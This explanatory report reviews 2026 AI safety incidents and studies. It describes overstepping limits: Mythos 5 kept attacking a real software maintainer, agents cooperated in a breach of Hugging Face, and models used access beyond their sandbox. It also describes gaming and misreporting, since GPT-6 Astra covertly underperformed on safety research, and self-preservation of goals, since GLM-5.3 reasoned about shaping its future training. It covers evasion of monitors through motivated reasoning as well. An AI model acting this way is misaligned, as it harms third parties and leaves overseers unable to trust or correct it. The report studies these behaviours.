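Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If this was an honest and reasonable mistake, the run would provide little evidence about whether the model would knowingly harm anyone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) tested this possibility by changing what the model was told.

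On a long task, a scaffold periodically replaces the record of the run with a shorter summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack and removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model continued from the edited summary, but another program returned made-up results for its commands so that nothing reached the internet. The researchers also asked the model directly whether continuing would harm a real person.

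Once about four statements had been added, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside its task. Yet when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 statements added. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

An explicit ban stopped most of the attacks, but facts that implied the same ban stopped none. Mythos 5 could draw the right conclusion from those facts when asked, but it didn't act on it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training in good conduct may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. Most of the other models they tested showed a similar gap, though for some it nearly disappeared when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

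When asked that question, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was fake. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many real programmers have such files. In 12%, it treated the 2026 date as a sign of an artificial world. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Claude models made fewer such arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

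Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. They hypothesize that training rewarded reasoning that reached convenient conclusions, whether or not they were true. Their evidence is indirect, because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, reading a model's reasoning is less useful for oversight. They note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

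The researchers then placed eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason in its reasoning when it made no attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
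| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose with capability, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's models don't fit this pattern, as their rate rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and then fell almost to zero in later models. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it couldn't work out how to succeed. A more skilled model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might therefore attack. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of room for its record in 153 of 200 runs.

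### Poor work on safety research

The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the software maintainer broke rules to finish a task that someone had given them. GPT-6 Astra's behavior is harder to explain this way. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that the model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

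OpenAI compared matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

The gap may mean that the model had a goal of its own. The tasks were matched, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain it. The model seems to have left undone more than a third of what it could have completed, though nobody had asked it to hold back and doing so didn't help with the task. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, so it may have been trying to keep research it disapproved of from succeeding.

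But training may have made the model both averse to work that looks harmful and unwilling to refuse it, which could lead to half-hearted work even if the model wasn't aiming at any result. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by changing the consequences of the work. If the model worked normally once it learned that nobody would use the code, or if it also interfered with a colleague's attempt to finish the job, that would suggest it cared about the outcome. A model that was merely reluctant would probably do equally poor work whether or not anyone would use the code. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, but didn't find the exact cause.

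The result is therefore good evidence of a preference that didn't come from the prompt, and weaker evidence of a goal. OpenAI says that openly refusing many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. The concealment is more worrying than the preference, particularly because OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasoned without any prompting about how its conduct in training would shape later models. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, reports this in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026). The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that a model could use the same reasoning to preserve bad goals.

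This reasoning is close to one of Omohundro's instrumental goals, preventing changes to one's own goals, and it takes more awareness of the model's own situation than anything the Hugging Face agents did. But it appeared only occasionally, and a model can write down such a thought without acting on it. If a model did act on it, its developers could no longer assume that good behaviour in training meant the training had worked.

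### Better behaviour and suspicion of being tested

Anthropic tests its models in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, which it deliberately weakens so that a model could leave if it tried. Mythos 5 used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The later and more capable Mythos 5.2 did so in only 3.1%, and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

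It is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use, because newer models more often suspect that someone is testing them. In AISI's simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in only 2% of runs. Later Claude models did so much more often, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, an AISI page from December 2026, reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in 96% of cases.

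A rough calculation shows that suspicion alone could account for the whole improvement. If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios too, behaved perfectly in those, and behaved exactly like Mythos 5 in the rest, its rate would be 4% of 39%, or about 1.6%, which is lower than the 3.1% that Anthropic measured.

That doesn't mean it did. The assumptions are extreme, since a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behavior, and Anthropic may well have trained Mythos 5.2 to respect limits better. But tests in which the model almost always says it suspects it is being tested can't settle the question. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude the same about the later Claude models in their own evaluation.

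A model may also behave worse when it suspects that its surroundings are simulated, since nobody gets hurt in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. Its 32% rate of attempted attacks may therefore overstate what it would do on the real internet, though the attacks were still outside its instructions. Models can also suspect a simulation when the work is real. OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76% of its staff's ordinary use of a model.

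### How often, and from what cause

The well-documented Hugging Face case shows that agents can cooperate in an attack nobody asked for, even when their developer meant to keep them apart. It can't show how often this would happen elsewhere, because the conditions were so unusual. The test had agents hack, gave many of them impossible tasks, and let some run for days. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had already found that models take forbidden shortcuts more often when the official route is blocked. AISI saw no clear indication that the activity in its own incident would occur outside tests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*.

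Anthropic came closest to counting such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Four in 481 million isn't a useful rate, because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access. The search flagged 9.2 million that did, and Claude itself reviewed them. An earlier, narrower search had missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. To estimate how often Claude does this when it can, Anthropic would need to know how many runs gave it a real opportunity.

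In all four cases, a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet, but Anthropic's testing partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude therefore had more reason to think its targets were fake than Mythos 5 had in AISI's test.

The causes are even harder to establish. AISI's replays show which information changed Mythos 5's conduct, but not how the model came to respond that way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months and would require much deeper access than outsiders have had.

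### Trained goals, unfinished plots and human choices

Bengio argues that training makes models behave as if they were seeking rewards, and he applies this argument to the incidents. He expects agents to communicate and coordinate whenever their goals overlap, even if nobody tells them to. The Hugging Face agents are consistent with this, since they had different tasks but all needed to get past the same scorer. He also expects such behaviour to become more severe as capabilities grow, unless developers change how they train the most advanced models. The figures for OpenAI's three models in AISI's scenarios are consistent with this second prediction. The figures for Claude are evidence against it, unless the later models behaved well only because they suspected they were being tested.

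In the Noema magazine article *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, the philosopher Ken Archer and the computer science student Nobel Suhendra (2026) describe language models as "plot extenders", which continue a story that people have already set in motion. They argue that a person whose plan keeps failing can step back and ask whether the plan makes sense, while a language model treats each failure as one more obstacle within the plot. On this view, the incidents show the limits of the models' intelligence rather than a new will of their own, though the systems still pose risks.

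Archer and Suhendra's account describes Mythos 5 well. The model had started on a story about a hacking exercise and fitted every new fact into it, including the date. The account doesn't fit the agent that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, or the runs in which Opus 5 rejected an attack as outside its task. Archer and Suhendra could reply that these models were only extending a different story, about a responsible assistant, but an account that allows for either behaviour can't predict which one a model will show. Even if the account is right, an attack is no less dangerous to the people it affects.

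Ethan Mollick, a management professor who writes about AI, gives more weight to people's decisions. His *Agency and Agents* (2026) defines agency as the initiative to act and argues that people's choices about how to use or constrain AI's agency will shape what follows. Several decisions in these incidents support his argument. AISI chose to leave internet access on. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents were using the shared software service to communicate as early as May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on an improvised message board, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, staff rebuilt the service after an outage, which erased the messages. Mollick says they hadn't understood how agents were using it, and the tests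 resumed within days.

These decisions gave the agents their opportunity but don't explain what they did with it. When AISI gave eight models the same simulated opportunities, the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver an attack ranged from 0% to 60%, depending on the model.
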